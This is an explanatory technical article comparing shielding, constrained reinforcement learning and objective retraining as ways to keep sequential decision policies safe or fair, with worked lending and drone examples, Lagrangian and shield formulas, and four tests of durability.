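# Constraining an AI policy's outputs or changing its objective: which lasts in sequential decisions?

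## What are the ways to make a trained decision policy behave, and what counts as lasting?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Robot controllers, bank scoring systems and language models that carry out tasks on a computer all have one. Engineers usually obtain a policy by training. They specify an objective, a quantity to maximise, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it does well on that quantity. The objective rarely covers everything people care about. A bank's scoring system trained to maximise profit may reject one group of applicants far more often than another, and a delivery drone trained for speed may fly too close to buildings. To improve the behaviour, engineers can correct the policy's outputs without changing the policy, or they can change the objective and train again. The two approaches can have quite different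 results when the system makes many decisions in a row, because each decision changes the circumstances of later ones.

### A lender with three places to intervene

Lending is the stock example in research on fairness over time. Srinivasan (2020) describes a simple version in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google toolkit for simulating such systems. Applicants come to a bank over many rounds. Each has a credit score and belongs to one of two groups, and the bank sees both before it accepts or rejects the applicant. An applicant's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and the same people may apply again later. Suppose the bank has trained a policy on profit alone, and the policy now approves far fewer applicants from one group than from the other.

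The bank could leave the trained policy alone and correct its decisions as they come out. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe a well-known method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The bank takes its existing system's scores and sets a separate cut-off for each group, chosen so that approvals meet a fairness criterion at the smallest loss. It needs past data on scores, group membership and repayment to set the cut-offs, but only an applicant's score and group to apply them. Cut-offs that differ by group may face legal challenges, as Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A rule like this is an output-layer constraint, which blocks or changes a policy's chosen actions without changing the policy. The robotics counterpart is a shield, which replaces or removes unsafe actions.

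The bank could instead put the requirement into training. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) searches for the most profitable policy among those that offer loans to both groups equally often, within a small tolerance. This is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping a separate measure below a set limit.

The remaining option is to retrain the policy on a different objective. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender whose objective can include a fairness term alongside profit, such as a penalty on the gap between the two groups' average wealth. When the penalty has a fixed weight, the lender has no separate rule to meet, and a wide gap lowers the quantity that training maximises.

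Training under a constraint can be hard to distinguish from changing the objective. Palit and colleagues adjust the weight during training, raising it while the lender violates the fairness requirement and letting it decay afterwards, which is a standard way to enforce a constraint. Still, this classification is common. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, also divides methods for safe learning into reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking actions at run time.

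### Why the sequence matters

Researchers usually model a problem like the lender's as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the standard account. At each step the decision-maker observes a state, here the scores, groups and requested loans of the people now applying. It takes an action, such as approving or rejecting a loan. It then receives a reward, a single number such as the interest on a repaid loan or the loss on a default, and moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, and a credit score alone may well not meet it.

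A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, define for a lender as the bank's expected total profit, with later profits counting for less. Written out round by round, that is

$$\text{expected return of } \pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

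Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, counting from round 0, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all histories possible under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from that state.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count in a decision. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such a decision-maker myopic. Suppose a first loan to applicants with no credit history loses the bank 10 on average, but the ones who repay come back with better scores and bring in an average of 30 in the next round, while a denial brings nothing in either round. With $\gamma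 = 0.9$ the loan is worth −10 + 0.9 × 30 = 17, so the bank should make it, but a myopic bank would refuse because it counts only the immediate loss of 10.

The same structure explains why a correction to one decision has effects beyond that decision. If someone overrules a denial, the applicant returns next time with a different score, for better or worse. How different depends on what one assumes about borrowers. Wen and colleagues represent the bank's estimate of an applicant's reliability by two running counts, roughly successes and failures. An applicant with counts of 6 and 4 has an estimated 60% chance of repaying. A repaid loan moves that to 7 out of 11, or 64%, and a default moves it to 55%. Their model also lets a denial add to the failure count, on the reasoning that a rejected applicant may turn to more expensive credit and end up poorer. If a denial counts for half a failure,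 the estimate drops to 57% though the applicant never missed a payment. Other models make other assumptions:

| Model | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Bank denies the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Estimated reliability rises | Estimated reliability falls | Estimated reliability can fall |
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises | Score falls | No change on average |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | Wealth stays the same | Wealth stays the same, but the group may apply less |

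These choices largely determine what a fairness rule can do in each model. For example, extra lending can leave borrowers worse off if a default lowers their score and a denial does not, but it cannot if a default carries no penalty for them.

The model in Palit and colleagues contains a feedback loop, meaning that a system's decisions change the people or data that its later decisions rest on. People in a group that the bank keeps rejecting gradually stop applying, so the bank collects little information about that group. The bank also observes repayment only for the loans it approves, so it never finds out which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

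In the lender's case, the reward in the formula is the bank's, so a bank can plan far ahead, with $\gamma$ close to 1, and still have no reason to care how its borrowers fare except where that affects profit. Wen and colleagues track outcomes for individuals separately, such as whether a person receives an offer, and apply the fairness requirement to those outcomes.

### Two fairness criteria

Demographic parity requires the bank to select two groups at equal rates. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among the people who would succeed, meaning here that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay and $A$ for the group, demographic parity is

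$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

and equal opportunity adds the condition $Y=1$ on both sides. The rate it equalises is the true positive rate.

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 80 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Here are two policies the bank might follow:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, out of 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Policy 1: approvals | 50 | 50 |
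| Policy 1: approvals among those who would repay | 48 (60%) | 36 (90%) |
| Policy 2: approvals | 64 | 36 |
| Policy 2: approvals among those who would repay | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) |

Policy 1 satisfies demographic parity but fails equal opportunity, because reliable applicants have a 60% chance of a loan in group A and a 90% chance in group B. Policy 2 does the reverse. A bank with perfect foresight would approve 80 people in A and 40 in B, which meets equal opportunity at 100% in both groups but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues make this a main argument for equal opportunity. They also object that demographic parity lets a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as approval rates match. But equal opportunity is harder to check, because it depends on who *would* repay, and nobody knows that for rejected applicants.

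Both definitions describe a single round, but they can be extended over time in more than one way. A per-decision fairness rule applies the criterion separately in each round, without regard to later effects, while long-run fairness applies it across a series of rounds. Wen and colleagues take the long-run approach to demographic parity, requiring the two groups' discounted totals of loan offers to match, so a shortfall in one round can be made up in another. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) keeps the fairness requirement at every step but lets the training algorithm steer the population towards states in which meeting it requires less sacrifice.

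Srinivasan notes that meeting a criterion in each round does not guarantee meeting it over all rounds combined. Suppose the bank satisfies equal opportunity each year by approving 50% of reliable applicants from both groups in the first year and 90% from both in the second. If group A had 100 reliable applicants in the first year and 10 in the second, and group B had 10 and then 100, the bank's two-year approval rates would be 54% for A and 86% for B.

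### Four tests of durability

A claim that a method produces lasting good behavior in a policy could mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

A system passes the compliance test if its decisions keep obeying the rule for as long as the constraint is on. One measures violations, such as collisions per flight or the gap in approval rates each quarter. For some shields, engineers can prove compliance in advance by computing which actions leave the system able to avoid every unsafe state whatever happens next, and permitting only those. But the proof is about a model of the environment, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that a shield offers no protection from a danger that the model wrongly marks as harmless. The lender has a similar problem, because cut-offs that equalised approval rates among last year's applicants may not do so among this year's.

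The outcome test is whether the people or things the rule was meant to protect do better over time. Liu and colleagues measure the expected change in a group's average credit score after a round of lending, and call it improvement, stagnation or decline if it is positive, zero or negative. If the score rises but would have risen more under a profit-maximising bank with no fairness rule, they say the rule has done "relative harm". For a drone, following the rule is nearly the same as achieving the outcome, because people want it not to hit buildings. A lender can follow its rule without helping borrowers, since an equal approval rate is only a stand-in for how they fare. The test also requires choosing which outcome to measure, such as average score, wealth or the number of loans received, and these may not move together.

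The removal test checks what behaviour remains when the constraint is gone, which compliance under the constraint cannot show. A safety filter, a control-engineering method similar to a shield, can be placed on any policy without retraining it, but Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, point out that the guarantee then covers only the filtered action, not the policy underneath. In their experiments with a simulated racing car, they run the trained network without a filter and count the share of episodes in which it breaks the limits. A fair test also needs a comparison policy that never had the constraint, because otherwise good behaviour after removal might just mean that the task was easy. In lending, the test has to cover the borrowers as well as the policy, because the rule may have changed both. The bank could immediately return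 to its old habits while the people who built up their scores under the rule keep some of the gain.

Finally, the retraining test asks whether good behaviour survives further training, on new data or for a new purpose. Operators update deployed systems all the time, often for reasons unrelated to safety. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports a clear example of this test on language models that anyone can download and modify. The researchers took models with a safeguard against hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, trained them further on economics texts, and compared their accuracy on hazardous questions and on economics questions before and after. Both comparisons are necessary because a safeguard that lasted only by making the model unable to learn anything new would be of little use. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial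 models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) use "persistent" in a different sense, to describe behaviour that holds up under adversarial pressure. A model could have that property and still lose its good behaviour in the next round of training.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Correcting a lender's outputs can keep approval rates equal in every round while the protected group's scores fall. A shield stays in force when engineers retrain the policy beneath it, so the combined system may keep complying even if the policy on its own has become worse. A policy trained on a changed objective trivially passes the removal test because it has no constraint to remove, but the method doesn't rule out a violation on the next decision.

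## How do shielding, constrained reinforcement learning and retraining work?

The three methods translate a rule such as "never hit a building" into different mathematical forms, and many of their strengths and failures come from this step. A shield turns the rule into a set of forbidden actions for each situation. Constrained reinforcement learning turns it into a limit on the average number of collisions, and retraining usually turns it into a penalty subtracted from the reward for each collision.

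### Computing a shield

A useful shield has to intervene well before anything goes wrong. If a car is heading for a cliff, a rule against driving over the edge does no good once the car is too close to stop, so the shield has to make it brake earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automate the calculation of how much earlier. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A policy opens and closes the inflow valve, and training rewards it for saving energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

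Engineers start by writing the requirements down precisely. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which **G** means "at every step" and **X** means "at the next step". The wear rule for closing the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

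With one step per second, this means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. A matching rule covers opening. Such rules forbid something bad from ever happening. A requirement that something good eventually happens is harder to enforce, because no finite record proves that a system has broken it. For example, a drone that has not delivered its parcel yet might still do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a partial remedy: blocking actions that put the goal out of reach, such as flying around until the battery can no longer last the trip.

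This kind of shield also needs a model of the environment. The model lists what could happen after each action, but it doesn't need probabilities. It may include events that never occur, but it must not leave out any that do. Engineers can keep the model small by dropping anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use. The tank's model, combined with the rules, has 602 states.

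An algorithm then sorts these states by working backwards. It marks every state that already breaks a rule. Next it marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, given the worst the environment could do. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. The unmarked states form the largest set from which the system can stay safe forever. If $S_{\text{ok}}$ contains the states that break no rule, the safe set $W$ is the largest set that satisfies

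$$W = \{\, s \in S_{\text{ok}} : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W \,\}$$

The definition refers to itself, which is why the algorithm needs repeated passes. In each state of $W$, the safe actions are the ones that cannot lead out of it:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every state that could follow } a \text{ in } s \text{ belongs to } W \,\}$$

You can check the result for the tank by hand. If the level is 94 litres and the valve is closed, opening it commits the system to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow, so the level could reach 100 and break the rule. At 93 litres, the worst case is 99. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3. While the system runs, the shield checks whether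 each chosen action is on the safe list for the current state.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and always has an action to offer. They also prove that it blocks no more than it has to. For every blocked action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which taking the action would create a chance of violation that no later action could remove. The action might have been harmless in the real environment, but nobody could tell that from the model.

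Control engineers apply the same idea to systems whose states, such as position and speed, vary continuously. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call $W$ the maximal controlled-invariant safe set. They define a perfect safety filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe, and they prove that training behind such a filter need not reduce long-run performance below that of the best safe policy. For complicated systems, computing the exact set is usually impossible. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, divide the state space into small boxes and simulate each action from sample points in every box to see which boxes it can lead to. The shield's safety is supported by statistical evidence but not proved, because the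 samples may miss a dangerous transition and the shield may then allow an unsafe action.

### Blocking, replacing or adjusting an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways engineers can enforce the list of safe actions into blocking (which it calls masking), replacement and projection. Imagine a policy that sets the speed of a drone flying towards a wall. A shield limits the speed, in metres per second, to half the drone's distance from the wall in metres. The limit is 5 metres per second at 10 metres and 1 metre per second at 2 metres. Suppose that at 2 metres the policy would choose 3 metres per second.

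Under blocking, the shield removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses, so the policy picks from speeds up to 1. Under replacement, the policy chooses first and the shield swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, perhaps a fixed emergency action such as hovering or a random draw from the safe actions. Projection also acts after the choice, but selects the safe action $\tilde{a}$ closest to the chosen action $a$:

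$$\tilde{a} = \underset{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\min}\ \text{distance}(a, a')$$

In this example the drone would fly at 1 metre per second.

Blocking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, and a fast way to compute most of that list. Replacement can work with a single known safe action, so it suits systems that have an emergency brake but little computing time. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy rank actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, so it doesn't suit a lender's choice between approving and rejecting, which has no "nearest" alternative. With only two actions, blocking one has the same effect as replacing it with the other.

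The drone's speed limit is a simple case of a control barrier function, a common tool for projection. Engineers pick a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary, and they allow only actions for which

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Here $h$ is the distance to the wall and $\alpha(h)=h/2$. The drone may approach the wall, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. A heavier drone that cannot change speed at once would need a more complicated $h$, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that finding a suitable function is hard when obstacles move.

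Projection can also use model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. The shield searches for a short sequence of actions that ends in a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe. If the search fails, the system carries out the rest of its previous plan. Krasowski and colleagues tested blocking, replacement and projection on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. None of the shielded systems broke the safety limits, and after training they performed about as well as unshielded ones. These are small, well-understood tasks, so the results are better evidence of whether the methods are sound than of how they would scale.

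### Two meanings of "pre" and "post"

Papers use the terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" differently. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they describe position. A pre-shield restricts the options before the policy chooses, a post-shield corrects the choice afterwards, and either can run during training. Alshiekh and colleagues call these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shields. Brorholt and colleagues use the terms mainly to describe timing. Their pre-shield is active while the policy learns, and their post-shield appears only at deployment. A shield that replaces actions throughout training is therefore a post-shield by position and a pre-shield by timing. Brorholt and colleagues report that pre-shielding performs better, but they compare a shield present in training with one added afterwards, so their result does not show that restricting the policy's options works better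 than replacing its actions.

### Shields that accept some risk

Absolute safety is often impossible. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft may behave in any way, so a worst-case calculation might leave $W$ empty. Probabilistic shields use a model with probabilities and allow an action if its risk stays below a threshold. They usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead, because an accident with even a tiny chance at every step is almost certain to happen eventually.

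Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ over a horizon of $h$ steps as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s',\, h-1)$$

Here $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ within the remaining steps. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of an immediate crash and otherwise leads to a place where even the safest flying has a 1% risk of crashing. The action's total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or just under 3%. A shield with a 3% threshold allows the action, while one with a 1% threshold blocks it. If no action passes, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky one.

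The formula assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action, but the real policy may behave differently, so the threshold does not cap the risk of the whole flight. Suppose a shortcut carries a 5% risk of a crash each time the drone takes it, and a perfectly safe option is always available afterwards. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the shortcut every time, but a policy that takes it 20 times crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but that is harder to compute, and it would block actions because of past risks that caused no crash.

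A shield can also miss danger that lies just beyond its horizon. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a system can then end up in a state where every available action is risky. They set the threshold relative to the safest action in each state, so at least one action always remains available, though in a bad enough state that action may be very dangerous. Their shield does its calculations during operation, which avoids analysing every state in advance. A service robot, for instance, can work out which turns are safe while it crosses a corridor, as long as it can wait at the end if the calculation isn't finished.

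Allowing a little risk can improve performance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that delivers parcels among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind pushes it off course. A shield that allows no risk over 20 steps makes the drone take a longer route. With risk thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone can fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learns faster and earns more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

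### What a shield guarantees

A worst-case shield prevents every violation if its assumptions hold, however bad the underlying policy is. No amount of training can guarantee this, which explains much of the appeal of shields, but the assumptions are demanding.

- The model must include everything the environment can do that matters for safety.
- The system must start inside the safe set. By definition, every state in that set has at least one safe action, but the set may be empty if the rules are too strict for the environment.
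- The shield must identify the current state correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's software relies on a user-written function that converts sensor readings into states of the model, and an error there makes the shield look up the wrong state.

Engineers sometimes weaken the safety rule to make its assumptions easier to meet. Krasowski and colleagues explain that practical systems often guarantee only "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't cover unavoidable accidents that others cause. For example, a robot that stands still while someone runs into it satisfies the rule. This compromise is sensible, but people can still get hurt around a system that is "provably safe".

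The other difficulty is the number of states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports methods that handle billions of states, but realistic environments can have far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool still lists states one by one, which limits it to small problems. Users who work outside its ready-made grid worlds must also write the model themselves in a specialist language.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

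Constrained reinforcement learning needs no such model. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from two signals, a reward and a cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe the usual framework, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary decision process a cost $c_t$ at each step, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in a danger zone, and a budget $d$. The aim is to find

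$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ is its counterpart for cost, with $c_t$ in place of $r_t$.

For small problems with a known model, linear programming finds the exact answer. Neural-network policies need the approximate methods below.

The budget applies to the average cost over all histories, so it does little to limit any particular one. Without discounting, if an accident has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that has one accident in every hundred runs meets the constraint exactly. Discounting loosens the constraint further. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident 100 steps from now counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

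The worst runs can have much higher costs than the average shows. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a task where a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal. Under constrained policy optimization, the average cost was 17, but the 99th percentile was 73. Training with no constraint gave similar figures, 20 and 68, so the constraint evidently had little effect here and the comparison doesn't test the method. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can react to it, reduced the average to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to 0.

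If costs are never negative, setting the budget for average cost to zero leaves no room for any violation, but training under such a tight limit is difficult. Oh and colleagues treat a zero budget as the limiting case in which a constrained process requires complete safety. Earlier work on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, used a budget of 25. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered it to 0, the usual Lagrangian methods became unstable and earned little reward.

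### The Lagrangian method and its oscillations

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty whose size changes during training. They work with the combined quantity

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of going over budget. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

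where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while it has budget to spare. In theory, the process can settle on the best policy that meets the constraint.

Before settling, the cost and the multiplier tend to swing back and forth. Suppose the budget is 25, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. If successive policies have costs of 45, 40 and 30, the multiplier rises to 2, 3.5 and then 4. When the cost reaches the budget of 25, the multiplier stays at 4, its highest value so far, and continues to push the cost down to 15 and then 10. The multiplier falls only once the cost is below budget, first to 3 and then to 1.5. The penalty for unsafe behavior is now weaker, so training favors reward again, and the cost climbs back above 25 while the multiplier is still low.

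Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and when used alone this typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind. They add two terms, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. On a simulated four-legged robot, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The benefit may depend on the task, since *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this method and a plain Lagrangian one on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

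Instability in the multiplier remains an open problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller for the multiplier and shows that the earlier update rules are special cases of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. That paper addresses state-wise safety, a stricter goal that requires a separate multiplier for each state, estimated by a neural network. The network can spread penalties from a hazard to safe states nearby, or lose a valid penalty once the policy stops visiting the dangerous state.

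Oscillation matters mainly when violations during training happen in the real world. In a simulator they do no harm, and an engineer can wait for the process to settle. When a robot learns in a factory or a bank learns on actual applicants, the intermediate policies do real damage. Training may also stop while the policy is over the constraint limit, which would leave the deployed policy over it too.

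### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. At each update the algorithm has data only from the current policy $\pi_k$. From these data it can estimate how the reward and the cost would change under a new policy, but the estimates are reliable only if the new policy is similar to the old one. The algorithm therefore solves

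$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \leq d, \quad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \leq \delta$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with the current policy's average there, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The expectations run over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new one would take. The last condition keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, below a small number $\delta$. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no nearby policy meets it, the algorithm takes a step that aims only to reduce cost, regardless of reward.

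The method also comes with a bound on the damage a single update can do:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \leq d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. This is weaker than it may sound. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the worst case the bound allows could be far over budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent extension, also describes the original method as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, which is not the same as preventing violations. The working algorithm then adds approximations of its own. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

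In experiments, constrained policy optimization did much better than the bound requires, keeping the cost close to its limit. Simulated robots, from a simple point to a humanoid, earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying within a narrower safe area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. A Lagrangian baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. In one case, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier adjusted. On the simplest robot, starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations but could severely reduce the reward.

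Later comparisons were less favourable to constrained policy optimization. Stooke and colleagues cite tests on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. *GUARD* (2023), a larger benchmark, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. Constrained policy optimization and similar methods earned about as much reward as unconstrained training but gave up safety to do so, especially on complex robots. The guarantee at each step is therefore probably a poor reason to choose constrained policy optimization for a complex system.

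### Retraining on a changed objective or new data

The simplest way to retrain a policy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward and continue training:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$$

Training with a fixed penalty is close to the Lagrangian method. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant. But, as with the simulated lender's fixed-weight penalty, training has no budget $d$ to meet, and the policy ends up at whatever level of cost maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times that cost. If the penalty for a collision is 5 points and the shortcut that risks one saves 1 point, the best policy takes the shortcut whenever the chance of collision is below 20%.

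Choosing the penalty size is difficult because behaviour can change abruptly with it. When Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 produced policies that collected reward but severely violated the constraint. With a penalty of 5, the robot satisfied the constraint but never learned to earn reward. A value between the two may work, but finding it takes more training runs.

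For some problems, no fixed penalty weight works. In a small example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to $\sin x \leq \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the right answer is 30 degrees. With a penalty of weight $c$, the problem becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1 the answer is 90 degrees, which breaks the constraint, and for any $c$ above 1 it is 0 degrees, which is needlessly strict. A Lagrangian method does find 30 degrees, but only with a damped update like that of Stooke and colleagues. This is a toy problem without sequential decisions, so it does not prove that the robot had no workable penalty, but it shows that tuning the weight for longer will not always help.

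Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Trial and error with penalties took seven complete training runs to get within a percentage point of the target, while a constrained method could do it in one. They also raise a concern about accountability. If a company relaxes a stated limit on unsafe responses, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Their concern seems right, although a stated limit helps only if somebody measures whether the deployed system meets it.

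Large penalties do not guarantee safety either. Brorholt and colleagues trained a policy to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. The penalty was 1 point for each hit and 1,000 points for letting the ball stop bouncing. The policy used only about 48 hits in two minutes, but it could still let the ball stop.

Retraining can also use new data instead of a new penalty. In fine-tuning on examples, people supply situations paired with the right action, and training raises the probability the policy assigns to those actions. A bank, for example, could use past decisions its reviewers have corrected. This method needs no cost function or model of the environment, but the examples cover only some situations, and nothing limits how the policy changes in the others.

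When good behaviour is easier to recognise than to demonstrate, as with many answers from a language model, people can compare pairs of outputs instead. A common method fits a reward model $R$ to these comparisons by assuming that people prefer output A to output B with probability

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to people choosing A 88% of the time. Further training then maximises

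$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The second term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. It limits only the total change, so the policy could lose a rare safety behaviour with little increase in divergence. The result also depends on how well the reward model predicts people's judgements of outputs unlike those they compared.

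All forms of retraining require access to the policy's parameters. Users without that access can still add a shield if they can intercept the policy's actions.

### Requirements, guarantees and costs

| | Shielding | Constrained reinforcement learning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | A precise rule, a model of everything relevant to safety, and a reliable reading of the current state | A measurable cost, a budget, and an environment where the policy can make mistakes | Access to the policy's parameters, plus a penalty, examples or human comparisons |
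| Guarantees | No violations if the model is correct and the system starts safe; a probabilistic shield limits only the risk of each step, assuming careful behaviour afterwards | Average cost within budget if training converges; single violations remain possible | No fixed limit on violations |
| Costs | Modelling effort, computation, a check at every decision, and sometimes lower reward | Unstable training, and violations while the policy learns | Repeated runs to find a good penalty, or the collection of new data; possible side effects on other behaviour |
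| Leaves unchanged in the policy | Everything, if engineers add the shield after training; a shield present in training affects what the policy learns | No particular behaviour, since training can alter the whole policy in pursuit of reward within the budget | No particular behaviour, though a penalty on divergence limits the overall change |

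## When does a constraint on outputs give the same behaviour as a changed objective?

A task with only two decisions is enough to distinguish the methods. Each episode starts at a fork. Branch 1 leads to a choice between a forbidden action with a reward of 10 and a permitted one with a reward of 0. Branch 2 leads to a permitted action with a reward of 6. The episode then ends, and rewards are not discounted.

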